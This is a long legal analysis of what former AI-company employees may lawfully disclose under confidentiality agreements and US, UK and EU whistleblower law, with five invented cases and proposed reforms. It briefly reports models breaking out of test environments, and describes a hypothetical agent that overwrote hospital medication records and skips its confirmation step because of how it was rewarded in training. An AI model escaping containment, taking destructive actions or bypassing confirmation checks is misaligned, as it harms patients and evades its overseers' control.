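An employee who answers an evaluator's questions on the company's instructions does not breach the confidentiality agreement, because the company has consented. It is harder to tell whether that consent covers an employee who answers a question nobody foresaw or uses a private messaging app. The company could fairly say that it authorised a review, not every conversation with the reviewers. The employee could reply that the company was still writing its rules during an unprecedented investigation, which is what the three researchers say happened.

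Consent protects the employee from a contract claim but does not make the conversation a protected disclosure. Section 1102.5 does not list outside evaluators such as METR among its permitted recipients. Korbak's best argument under that section might instead rest on its protection for employees whom a company punishes because it believes that they "may disclose" a violation to the government. Nolan reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week that the dismissals became public, as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Nothing published shows that OpenAI feared what the researchers might tell his office, so the researchers would have to find evidence of that through a lawsuit.

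They could also argue that the company dismissed them for warnings they had given to managers and used the evaluator as a pretext. Balesni has called the firing "pretextual". But section 1102.5 would apply only if the warnings were about a suspected violation of law. Concern that models are becoming harder to monitor would not be enough unless it involved, for example, a breach of the company's published framework under SB 53.

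Other laws are broader. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. That wording could cover an outside evaluator whom a listed company has hired to investigate an incident. The company would reply that an independent evaluator does not work for it. If a court agreed, people who talk to the evaluator would lack this protection because of the same independence that makes its findings credible.

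British law deals with the problem more directly. Under section 43C(2) of the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker who makes a qualifying disclosure to someone else through a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. So if a London developer named METR as a recipient in its whistleblowing policy, staff who reported a skipped test to METR would be protected. The EU's Whistleblower Directive likewise lets companies appoint a third party to run their internal reporting channels. An invitation to examine one incident probably would not count as such a procedure or channel, so staff have good reason to ask for the rules in writing.

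### Coxon's resignation and other public warnings

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI researching pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune. Neither company had responded when the report was published.

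The passages the press quoted from Coxon were almost all opinion or prediction. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". The companies had already announced that their models had broken out of test environments. The closest he came to revealing inside information was saying that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, which several of them had already said publicly. He did not name a skipped test, describe a meeting or publish a document.

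Those posts contained little that a confidentiality agreement would have covered. Whistleblower laws would probably not have protected Coxon, though headlines called him a whistleblower, because he reported no particular violation and went straight to the public. He also needed little protection, since he had already resigned and his former employer had started removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements two years earlier.

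The disadvantage of opinions is that nobody can check them the way they can check whether a test ran. Anthropic could answer Coxon by talking about its commitment to safety, without producing any records. Yet the posts had a large effect. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits them with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. That may give Coxon too much credit, because the summer's hacks had already alarmed many people, but politicians clearly respond to more than evidence of a specific failure.

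Earlier critics also shared few facts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the insiders who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 called OpenAI reckless but gave few details. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI that October, complained of increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that he avoided openly attacking the company and that Altman was among those who commented on a draft of his post. Insiders may avoid specifics because they fear a lawsuit, but some may have no single failure to report, having concluded from hundreds of ordinary decisions that their company takes too many risks.

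Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, was more specific. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not approved the test beforehand. His account revealed no technical secrets but was precise enough for Microsoft to check and admit. His hiring agreement still bound him, so the lack of any reported lawsuit does not mean that the disclosure was lawful.

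### Why a subpoena overrides a promise of silence

A subpoena is a legal order to give evidence, and a private promise of confidentiality generally does not excuse someone from obeying it. Courts need evidence to decide cases correctly, and if private contracts could override subpoenas, any company could pay its former staff to agree not to testify against it. Many confidentiality agreements make an exception for disclosures required by law anyway.

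In an American civil case, a lawyer for either side can usually issue a subpoena without asking the judge first. The witness or the company then has to raise any objection. Under Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that demands privileged material, and may do so for one that demands trade secrets. A former employee who receives a subpoena should normally tell the company promptly, especially if the contract requires it, and should not hand over documents before the company has had a chance to object.

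A witness must answer the lawyers' questions, but this does not free them to discuss the same subject elsewhere. Suppose a former safety researcher testifies that nobody ran a promised test. Their confidentiality agreement still applies if a podcast host asks about the test the next day, though it protects much less once the testimony is in the public record.

Evidence can go to the other side's lawyers without becoming public. Under Rule 26(c), a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees trade secrets and other confidential business information. The strictest orders let only outside lawyers and approved experts see this material. A witness who passes it to a newspaper risks being held in contempt of court.

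Evidence is harder to keep secret once a party relies on it in court. In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the federal appeals court for the western states required "compelling reasons" to seal records connected to the main issues in a case, and held that embarrassment alone is not enough. A judge would therefore probably seal a test plan that contains attack prompts, but not an email in which a manager cancels the test. Privileged material is better protected, because a subpoena does not override privilege.

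### What came out in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. Witnesses gave much evidence about OpenAI's internal affairs that they had not previously given in public.

In an October 2025 deposition (sworn questioning before trial), Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo to OpenAI's independent directors before they dismissed Altman. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever reportedly had a mutual non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, but it would not have excused him from answering. In her 2024 interview, Toner had withheld the names of the executives who brought complaints and screenshots to the board. The deposition identified Sutskever as one of them and Mira Murati, then the chief technology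 officer, as the source of many of his screenshots. Testimony under subpoena can therefore reveal names that an earlier speaker chose to withhold.

Under questioning, Sutskever also acknowledged that he had relied heavily on Murati for the memo and had not checked some of its claims with the people involved. He said he had learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

Murati's testimony, which the jury saw on video, came closest to describing the typical governance failure. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. When she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, he gave a different account. Asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. Murati named the process, the statement and the person who contradicted it, while Toner had given no example in her public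 accusation about safety processes. Altman defended his honesty in his own testimony.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more advanced AI, testified under oath about the Bing test in India, which Kokotajlo had described to a newspaper two years earlier. She said that the model itself had posed no great risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. Toner and Tasha McCauley also gave evidence by video, and McCauley said that the board could not trust the information it was receiving.

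None of this led to a finding about whether Altman had lied. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its decision. Musk owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers chose many of the questions, so the testimony is not a balanced account of how OpenAI handled safety. But OpenAI's lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses, a check that posts on X don't get.

Twelve former OpenAI employees had tried to contribute without a subpoena. In April 2025 they asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case offer information or arguments. Campbell, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Jacob Hilton were among them, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them. They argued that OpenAI's leaders had told staff that control by the nonprofit was essential to the mission and had cited it to recruit people. They wrote that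 giving up that control would break a promise employees had relied on. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere".

Filing an amicus brief is legally riskier than giving compelled testimony. Nobody has ordered the filers to speak, so their confidentiality agreements still apply to whatever they volunteer. The twelve mostly described what leaders had told the whole staff about the company's structure, which involved no technical secrets and often matched public statements. A former employee who wants to reveal a more sensitive fact would be safer waiting for a subpoena, though one may never come.

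### Evidence to legislators

In September 2024, Saunders made one of the most specific disclosures when he testified to a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had gone long periods with vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He described the weaknesses as past and did not explain how to exploit them, which reduced the security risk of disclosing them publicly.

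Kokotajlo's testimony to another Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 was much closer to Coxon's posts. He said he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He gave expert opinion based largely on public material, putting the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% and quoting a published statement by an OpenAI researcher.

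Five days later, Coxon and other former insiders appeared before the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify. *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also sent representatives, who could not quantify the worst-case risk. At a hearing like this, legislators can question the company about an insider's claim on the same day, which a newspaper often cannot do.

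Most of these witnesses seem to have testified by invitation, not under subpoena, so they could not argue that a subpoena excused a breach of contract. Some whistleblower laws cover voluntary evidence. New York's section 740 counts an elected local body as a public body, so it could protect a New York employee who told the council about a violation or a specific danger. It would give much less protection for a forecast about superintelligence.

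A public hearing is also a bad place to reveal trade secrets, because a livestreamed answer is not given "in confidence", so section 1833 would not cover it. A witness with sensitive evidence should ask their lawyer to arrange a private submission to the committee.

### What these cases cannot show

Everyone described here is known because they spoke publicly, lost a job or testified. The section therefore leaves out people who chose to stay silent and people who accepted settlements whose existence is confidential. If most insiders who know about a skipped test say nothing, a list of people who spoke will make speaking look safer than it is.

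The list also omits the people for whom the law may have worked best. If someone reports confidentially to the SEC, a state attorney general or the EU's AI Office and their employer never finds out, the report leaves no public trace. A company may also fix a problem after an internal warning, and then nobody has a reason to write about it.

OpenAI features in most of these cases, but that does not prove that it treats insiders worse than its competitors do. It has had a public boardroom crisis and a lawsuit from an opponent rich enough to question its former executives under oath. A similar lawsuit against Google DeepMind or xAI might reveal just as much. Individual dismissals are also hard to interpret, because a company would give the public roughly the same explanation whether it wanted to remove a critic or had caught an employee mishandling secrets.

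## What could a former insider lawfully say in five typical cases?

The people in these five cases are invented. Each has left an AI developer without taking any documents and has not yet told anyone outside the company what they know. The four former employees signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, but the former director signed nothing. In this section, a disclosure is "protected" if a particular rule would probably defeat a claim against the speaker, "arguable" if competent lawyers would disagree about the outcome, and "exposed" if the company would probably win.

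### What all five can tell a lawyer

The law protects all five people when they talk to their own lawyers, for different reasons. Section 1833 lets the director and the Californian researcher describe trade secrets to a lawyer while investigating a suspected violation of law. In the UK, section 43D covers a worker getting legal advice. The employee in the EU relies mainly on national rules of professional secrecy. The fifth person has no secret to pass on, and complaining to one's own lawyer can hardly damage a company's reputation.

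The director needs to take the most care, because directors hear so much of their organisation's legal advice. Describing what the chief executive said is safer than repeating what the organisation's lawyers advised about it. Any of the five could lose the protection for what they tell their own lawyer if they expect the lawyer to pass the story to a newspaper, because they are then neither speaking in confidence nor asking for advice.

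### Case 1: the board heard a false account

The chief executive of a Delaware nonprofit told its board that a safety panel reviewed every model before release. A director later learned that the panel had never seen two of the models, and has since left the board.

A confidential letter to the attorney general of Delaware, or of California if the nonprofit operates there, is arguably lawful. The director still owes a duty of confidentiality, but attorneys general supervise charities, so the letter arguably serves the organisation's purpose. California's workplace notice, reproduced in Foothill College's *Whistleblower Posting Notice*, invites similar reports of "violations of fiduciary responsibility by a corporation" where the responsibility is owed to its shareholders, investors or employees. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the director would do better to write to the attorney general's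 charity lawyers than to call the hotline on the notice.

Employment statutes probably won't help if the organisation sues the director. According to Severson & Werson's *Brown v. City of Inglewood, 2023 Cal. App. LEXIS 501*, a California appeals court held in 2023 that section 1102.5 did not protect an elected city treasurer because it covers employees, not elected officials. An outside director would probably face the same objection. The disclosure would be protected if the director made it under subpoena. Evidence that the false account helped the organisation obtain money by fraud would also help the director, because courts are more willing to excuse people who report crimes.

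Telling an outside evaluator or a newspaper about the two models puts the director at legal risk, because only the board can release its secrets. The director has more freedom to discuss facts that somebody else has put on the public record. The Economic Security Project describes a letter in which a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI used evidence from Musk's lawsuit to question OpenAI's safeguards against conflicts of interest, which it could do without breaking a confidence. Similarly, if a witness described the safety panel in open court, the director could discuss that testimony with a reporter, but mentioning a third model that the witness had left out would be a new disclosure.

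### Case 2: the company skipped a test it had promised

A researcher in San Francisco tested models for biological risks. The company promises in its published framework to run such a test before every release, but in September 2026 it released a model without one. The researcher left in October.

A report to California's attorney general is protected from a lawsuit. SB 53 forbids developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent staff in this kind of job from making such reports. The researcher was an employee when they signed, so leaving should not make the clause valid. The researcher has only an arguable claim to compensation for retaliation, because neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 clearly covers a report made after the last day at work. Sending the report a day before leaving would have removed most of that doubt.

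The company may say that the researcher has misread the framework. Fortune (2026) reported a similar dispute, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said the group's interpretation was wrong, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". An insider reporting the same thing would not have to prove that this interpretation was right, since California requires only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. Ambiguous wording makes a penalty less likely, but the employee may still be protected.

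Section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency, so it matters little in practice that SB 53, as Tech Policy Press complains, does not make clear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. SB 53 also exempts a covered employee's report from California's public records law, so the company cannot obtain it with a records request. But the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

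The researcher takes a legal risk by talking to an outside evaluator. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices. An evaluator with that access could ask the company for the missing result, but a former employee has no role in the authorised review.

A newspaper interview also carries legal risk, although the researcher could argue that section 12964.5 voids any clause hiding unlawful acts in the workplace. It may be safer to alert a reporter using public documents. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. If the developer promises a test in its public framework but reports no result for it in the summary, the researcher can point to the two documents. But saying "I know why it's missing" would confirm something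 confidential.

### Case 3: the danger is real but lawful

A researcher in London knows that a released model gives unusually good help to people trying to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company tested the model honestly, discussed the result and released the model without breaking any law.

A researcher who reports this danger to an MP may be protected. The danger need not involve a breach of law, but it must be likely, which depends on the evidence. If the researcher knows only that the model scored well on a written exam about viruses, a tribunal could call the danger speculative, but if novices using the model succeeded in the company's laboratory trial, the report would probably be protected.

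Under *Onyango v Berkeley*, a disclosure can be protected even if the person making it has already left the job. The solicitor in that case complained about his old firm after leaving, and the firm then accused him of forgery, according to Thompsons, another law firm. Retaliation after the job ends must be closely connected to the job. Simmons & Simmons' *Employment Law Alert UK* (2025) reports that the appeal tribunal repeated this condition in the case of Christopher Day, a doctor. A company that blocks a former insider's share sale would find it hard to deny the connection.

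Telling an evaluator or the AI Security Institute is also arguably lawful. The researcher has not yet written to the company or an MP, so section 43G probably does not apply. They would have to show that the failure was exceptionally serious, or rely on the public-interest defence to breach of confidence, which is more likely to protect a discreet warning to someone able to act on it.

Going to the press is legally risky, partly because a story could lead would-be attackers to the model. The researcher could argue that the disclosure was lawful if the company and an MP had ignored them for months and the story named neither the pathogen nor the method.

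### When American law governs the shares

The London researcher probably has an employment contract with the British subsidiary under English law and a share agreement with the American parent, perhaps under Delaware law. The share agreement may let the parent cancel units held by anyone who harms its interests. The researcher needs to know whether British protection also applies to the share agreement.

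*Duarte v The Black and Decker Corporation & Anor* (2007) suggests that it does. Alexandre Duarte, a vice president based in Slough, had joined a bonus plan governed by Maryland law and promised in return not to work for certain competitors for two years. The High Court treated the plan as part of his employment contract, reasoning that companies should not be able to avoid the rules by moving some terms into a side agreement. The choice of Maryland law therefore could not remove employee protections that English law does not let a contract override. The judge gave provisions of the Employment Rights Act 1996 as an example of these protections. Section 43J is in that Act, although the case did not concern whistleblowing.

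A second case concerned which country's courts should decide. EMC, an American company, sued Petter, a former senior employee of its British subsidiary, in Massachusetts after he left for a competitor. It wanted to take back his vested stock units because of "detrimental activity", according to the US District Court for Massachusetts' *EMC Corporation v. Petter*. The stock plan specified Massachusetts law and gave that state's courts exclusive jurisdiction, as Locke Lord's *Enforcing US Stock and Bonus Plan Provisions Against UK Executives* explains. In 2015 the Court of Appeal in London nonetheless ruled that Petter was entitled to an order restraining the American lawsuit. It relied on European rules under which an employer may sue an employee only where the employee lives, according to Osborne Clarke. The UK has kept a similar rule in its own legislation since leaving the EU.

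Even if the researcher's report to an MP is protected, these cases make the shares only arguably safe. The Court of Appeal accepted that EMC was not Petter's employer in the domestic sense, as McDermott's *Ruling on UK Executive's Lawsuit Involving U.S.-Based Stock Option Plan* notes. That supports a parent company's argument that section 43J does not apply to its share agreement. The researcher could instead argue public policy, which the court in *Duarte* accepted as a reason to refuse to apply foreign law to a contract. But the parent may be able to cancel the units without suing, which would leave the researcher to start the lawsuit.

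Inside the United States, employees can also lose their home state's protection. PLANADVISER's *A Participant Lawsuit Against Employer Crosses State Lines* describes a sales representative in Maryland whose equity plan specified New Jersey law. The courts applied New Jersey law, and held that the unvested shares were not wages under Maryland law anyway. Californians are better protected, because Section 925 of the state's Labor Code generally lets people who live and work there cancel a clause that deprives them of California law's protection, unless their own lawyer negotiated it. But the section covers only terms that the employer required as a condition of employment, and a company could argue that accepting the shares was optional.

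### Case 4: the company never reported an incident

An employee in Dublin worked on the incident team of a developer whose model is among the most capable on the EU market. In September 2026 the model, working as an agent in a hospital's computer system, overwrote medication records. Two patients received the wrong doses and became seriously ill. Article 55 of the AI Act requires such developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but the developer did not report the incident.

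The Whistleblower Directive protects an employee who reports to the AI Office with reasonable grounds to think the incident met the legal definition, even if the company later shows that it fell just short. The accusation is also unusually easy to check, because the office knows what it has received. The answer would be different if the harm had occurred in a laboratory test before release, or if the employee had always worked in San Francisco under a Californian contract.

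Whether the Directive protects an employee who goes first to an evaluator or a newspaper is arguable, and much the same conditions apply to both. A company that has concealed an incident might also destroy the evidence, and that risk is one of the grounds for going public immediately under the Directive. The company would reply that the AI Office can demand its records and has had no chance to do so. If the employee reports to the office and it takes no appropriate action within three months, the employee is then protected in going public.

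The employee's shares are somewhat safer than the London researcher's. Mondaq points out that the Petter ruling was based on European rules, so the same principles may apply in Ireland. Article 24 of the Directive bars waivers even in an agreement with a parent company.

### Case 5: "The leadership is reckless"

A former employee in California accepted severance pay in return for signing a non-disparagement clause with no exception for opinions or true statements. They want to say only that the company's leaders are reckless.

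Saying this to the press leaves the employee open to a legal claim, even though it reveals less than any disclosure in the other four cases, because whistleblower laws protect information and the sentence contains almost none. Saying it to an evaluator also breaches the clause, though the company would struggle to prove any loss from a private remark. Whether the employee may say it to a public authority is arguable. A court would be reluctant to punish anyone for writing to the attorney general, but a bare opinion does not report a violation. If the employee also reported in the letter that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework, they would have much the same protection as the researcher in case 2.

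How a company pays for silence could also matter. ArentFox Schiff's *Post-Employment Payout of Incentive Plan Benefits Clears Barrier to Enforcement of Non-Competes* describes a case in which people who left Allegis and started a competing business had to repay their incentive payments with interest. The appeals court treated the ban on competing as a condition of payment, so it did not ask whether the ban was reasonable. An AI developer could pay severance in instalments that stop if the recipient criticises the company. But the Allegis panel was divided and the case concerned competition, so a court might be less willing to enforce a condition that requires silence about a public danger.

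A written release from the clause, like the one OpenAI sent to former staff in 2024, would free this person to speak, within the limits of defamation law.

| Case | Lawyer | Public authority | Outside evaluator | Press | Deciding rule | Fact that would change an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. False account to the board | Protected | Arguable | Exposed | Exposed | Fiduciary duty | A subpoena protects the director's testimony |
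| 2. Missing test, California | Protected | Protected from a lawsuit; arguable on retaliation | Exposed | Exposed | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Reporting before the last day secures the retaliation claim |
| 3. Lawful danger, London | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Exposed | Sections 43B, 43G and 43H | A trial in which novices succeeded protects the report to an MP |
| 4. Unreported incident, Dublin | Protected | Protected | Arguable | Arguable | Whistleblower Directive | Inaction by the AI Office protects going public |
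| 5. "Reckless", California | Protected | Arguable | Exposed | Exposed | The non-disparagement clause | A written release frees the speaker |

### Editing the report in case 4

Suppose the former employee in Dublin drafts this message to the AI Office:

> On 9 September the company's released model overwrote medication records at a hospital in Lyon, and two patients became seriously ill. My team finished a report for you on 14 September. The company's lawyers advised that the incident did not count. I could see all outgoing reports until I left on 16 October, and this one was not among them. The model skips its confirmation step if a file contains the line I have copied below. It does this because of how the company rewarded it in training. The next model, due in January, has the same flaw.

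The first, second and fourth sentences reveal the governance failure by showing that there was a serious incident, that the company knew about it, and that more than a month later it had not told the office. None of this would help a competitor build a model or an attacker misuse one. The fourth sentence is limited to what the employee saw, since the company might have sent the report the following week.

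The sentence about the lawyers should go. The Directive does not override legal privilege, and the company's failure to report does not depend on what its lawyers thought.

The copied line is a technical secret that someone could also use to repeat the accident. It doesn't help prove that the company withheld a report, so Article 21, which protects only what is necessary to reveal the breach, might not cover it. The employee could instead write, "I know the cause and can explain it to your technical staff." The office may well ask for the explanation, because it needs to know whether other hospitals are at risk. Answering through its secure inbox would then be much easier to justify as necessary. The employee can leave out the sentence about training, since the office can get those details from the company.

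The last sentence is harder to judge because it reveals an unreleased product and a weakness in it, but also lets the office know that only the time until January is left to prevent the same accident. It belongs in the message to the office. In a newspaper, it would alert attackers to a flaw in a model that hospitals are still using, so the employee should leave it out unless the release is close and the office has done nothing.

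A version for a newspaper could be shorter: "In September the company's model seriously harmed two hospital patients. EU law required the company to tell the AI Office. When I left five weeks later, I had seen no sign that it had." This leaves out the hospital's name, which the AI Office needs but readers do not, and which could help someone identify the patients. Even without the technical secrets, the rest of the story is not public information, so the employee would still have to meet the Directive's conditions for going public.

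## Would the proposed reforms strike a better balance?

In four of the five cases, a newspaper interview would leave the speaker exposed. The best-known proposal to change that is "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which 13 people signed in June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Hilton and Saunders were among those who gave their names. Six people signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues quote the signatories' complaint that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

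The letter asked companies, not legislators, to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. Current and former staff would have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Staff could also raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property.
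4. Companies would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth principle drew the most criticism. The signers agreed that people should try an anonymous process first, but only once an adequate one existed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected on X that the principle would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risks without disclosing confidential material.

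Achiam's objection is strong against disclosing attack prompts and model weights, but much weaker against disclosing that nobody ran a promised test. The third principle might be enough to permit that second kind of disclosure, because a skipped test is probably not a trade secret.

### What developers have promised since

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. That month, Anthropic added promises about dissent to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks.

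| Principle | Closest published promise | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Anthropic said its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists | OpenAI's 2024 release of former staff left mutual clauses in place |
| Anonymous process | OpenAI has an anonymous hotline; Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its scaling policy | A direct route to an independent expert body |
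| Open criticism | Anthropic's promise covers public safety concerns | A clear rule on which non-public facts a critic may mention |
| No retaliation for a last-resort disclosure | None from any large developer, it appears | The whole principle |

Most developers have published less. AIWI is campaigning for them to release their internal policies, and SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous channel whether or not they publish its rules. A company can also rewrite a voluntary policy, or interpret it narrowly once someone relies on it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 made a similar complaint.

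### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two more senators from each party. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a companion bill in the House, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

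The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors, and it applies to almost any employer, not only to large developers. It does not mention outside directors. It would let people report three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system
- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
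- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security

The person needs only a reasonable belief. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board about weak security would fit the first category well.

The permitted recipients are regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the authority to deal with the problem. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list.

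An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to a federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not decided within 180 days. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A successful employee would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

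The bill allows up to six years to bring a court case, but an employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure for that complaint from an aviation whistleblower law, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress changes that deadline, an employee who waits a year may well be too late.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and it does not extend section 1833's trade secret immunity to disclosures about dangers that involve no violation of law. If an employee sent a regulator secret test data about such a danger, the company could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. The employee would be safer describing the danger without the data.

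### Where the federal proposals stand

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but no committee vote has been reported.

Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Offering an amendment does not guarantee a vote on it, and the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) lists more than 100 amendments to the defence bill for 13 July alone. One is from Grassley and Coons, though the list does not give its subject. Congress does not appear to have adopted the protections, and unpassed bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

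The third proposal is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. Its whistleblower section is narrower than Grassley's bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the section protects employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, and provides the same double back pay. The summary mentions no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

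However, the draft would create more violations to report. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it or face fines of up to $1 million a day, so skipping a promised test would break federal law.

For three years, the draft would also displace state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that this would raise the leading state protections to a national standard. Critics reply that it would make a state minimum the federal maximum, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The critics have a point about whistleblowers, because SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful catastrophic risks, and Californian safety staff would lose that protection if the draft displaced it without replacing it. The draft expressly spares general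 laws such as sections 1102.5 and 740.

Many observers expect the draft to fail in committee or in the House, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for voting on three other AI bills, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

### Must the company have failed to respond?

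Supporters of Grassley's bill have criticized it in detail. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), a joint analysis by AIWI and a think tank, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, proposes about a dozen changes. The first is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", so that a report of a substantial and specific danger would qualify on its own.

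They argue that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition, that courts would need years to define it, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The company in Bullock and Arnold's cyberattack example would use this defense, because it had added safeguards, even though its own staff thought them weak.

Gitau and colleagues probably overstate the burden when they write that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. The bill protects anyone who reasonably believes the conduct qualifies, so it should cover an engineer who had watched testers defeat the safeguards in an afternoon. The phrase also has a sensible purpose. Safety teams find dangers every week and fix most of them, and a company may fairly object if employees can report each one to a regulator before anyone has had time to work on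 it.

But delay is also the best reason to delete the phrase. An employee who learns on Monday that the company will release a dangerous model on Friday may not yet be able to show that the company has failed to respond adequately. A confidential report to an official does little harm if the company turns out to be dealing with the problem already.

### State laws and outside evaluators

The only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, while most American AI safety law comes from the states. An employee who reports a breach of SB 53 would have no claim under the bill unless the breach also involved a danger or a federal offence. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to reports of state AI law violations and to reports made to state regulators. They concede that a federal remedy for reporting state violations adds legal complications. Californians would mostly gain better remedies,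 since section 1102.5 already protects them. The change would matter more to an employee of the same company in a state with weak whistleblower laws.

The bill leaves a bigger gap for outside evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, but a researcher at an evaluator often tests a model under an unpaid partnership with the developer. That researcher might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They cite *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors. LawAI also wants to cover independent and voluntary testers, at least when they report confidentially to the government.

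Back pay is useless to an evaluator whom the developer never paid. The evaluator stands to lose access to the next model, and a court may hesitate to order a company to restore a critic's access. Developers might also grant less access if doing so carried a legal risk. The change would not have helped Korbak, Wang and Balesni, because it would protect evaluators who report to officials but not employees who talk to evaluators.

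### Worked example: double back pay and lost equity

Double back pay may leave out most of what an AI employee loses. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

Suppose an engineer earns a salary of $280,000 a year and receives shares that vest evenly over four years and were worth another $280,000 a year when granted. After two years, the engineer reports a skipped test to a regulator, and the company fires the engineer and cancels all the shares, vested and unvested. The share price has tripled since the grant. The engineer wins the case a year later, having earned nothing in the meantime, and does not return to the company.

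The engineer has lost $280,000 in salary, $1.68 million in vested shares and $1.68 million in unvested shares, or $3.64 million in total. The award before interest and legal costs depends on how the court treats the shares.

| How the court treats equity | Award | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Back pay means salary only, with nothing for shares | $560,000 | 15% |
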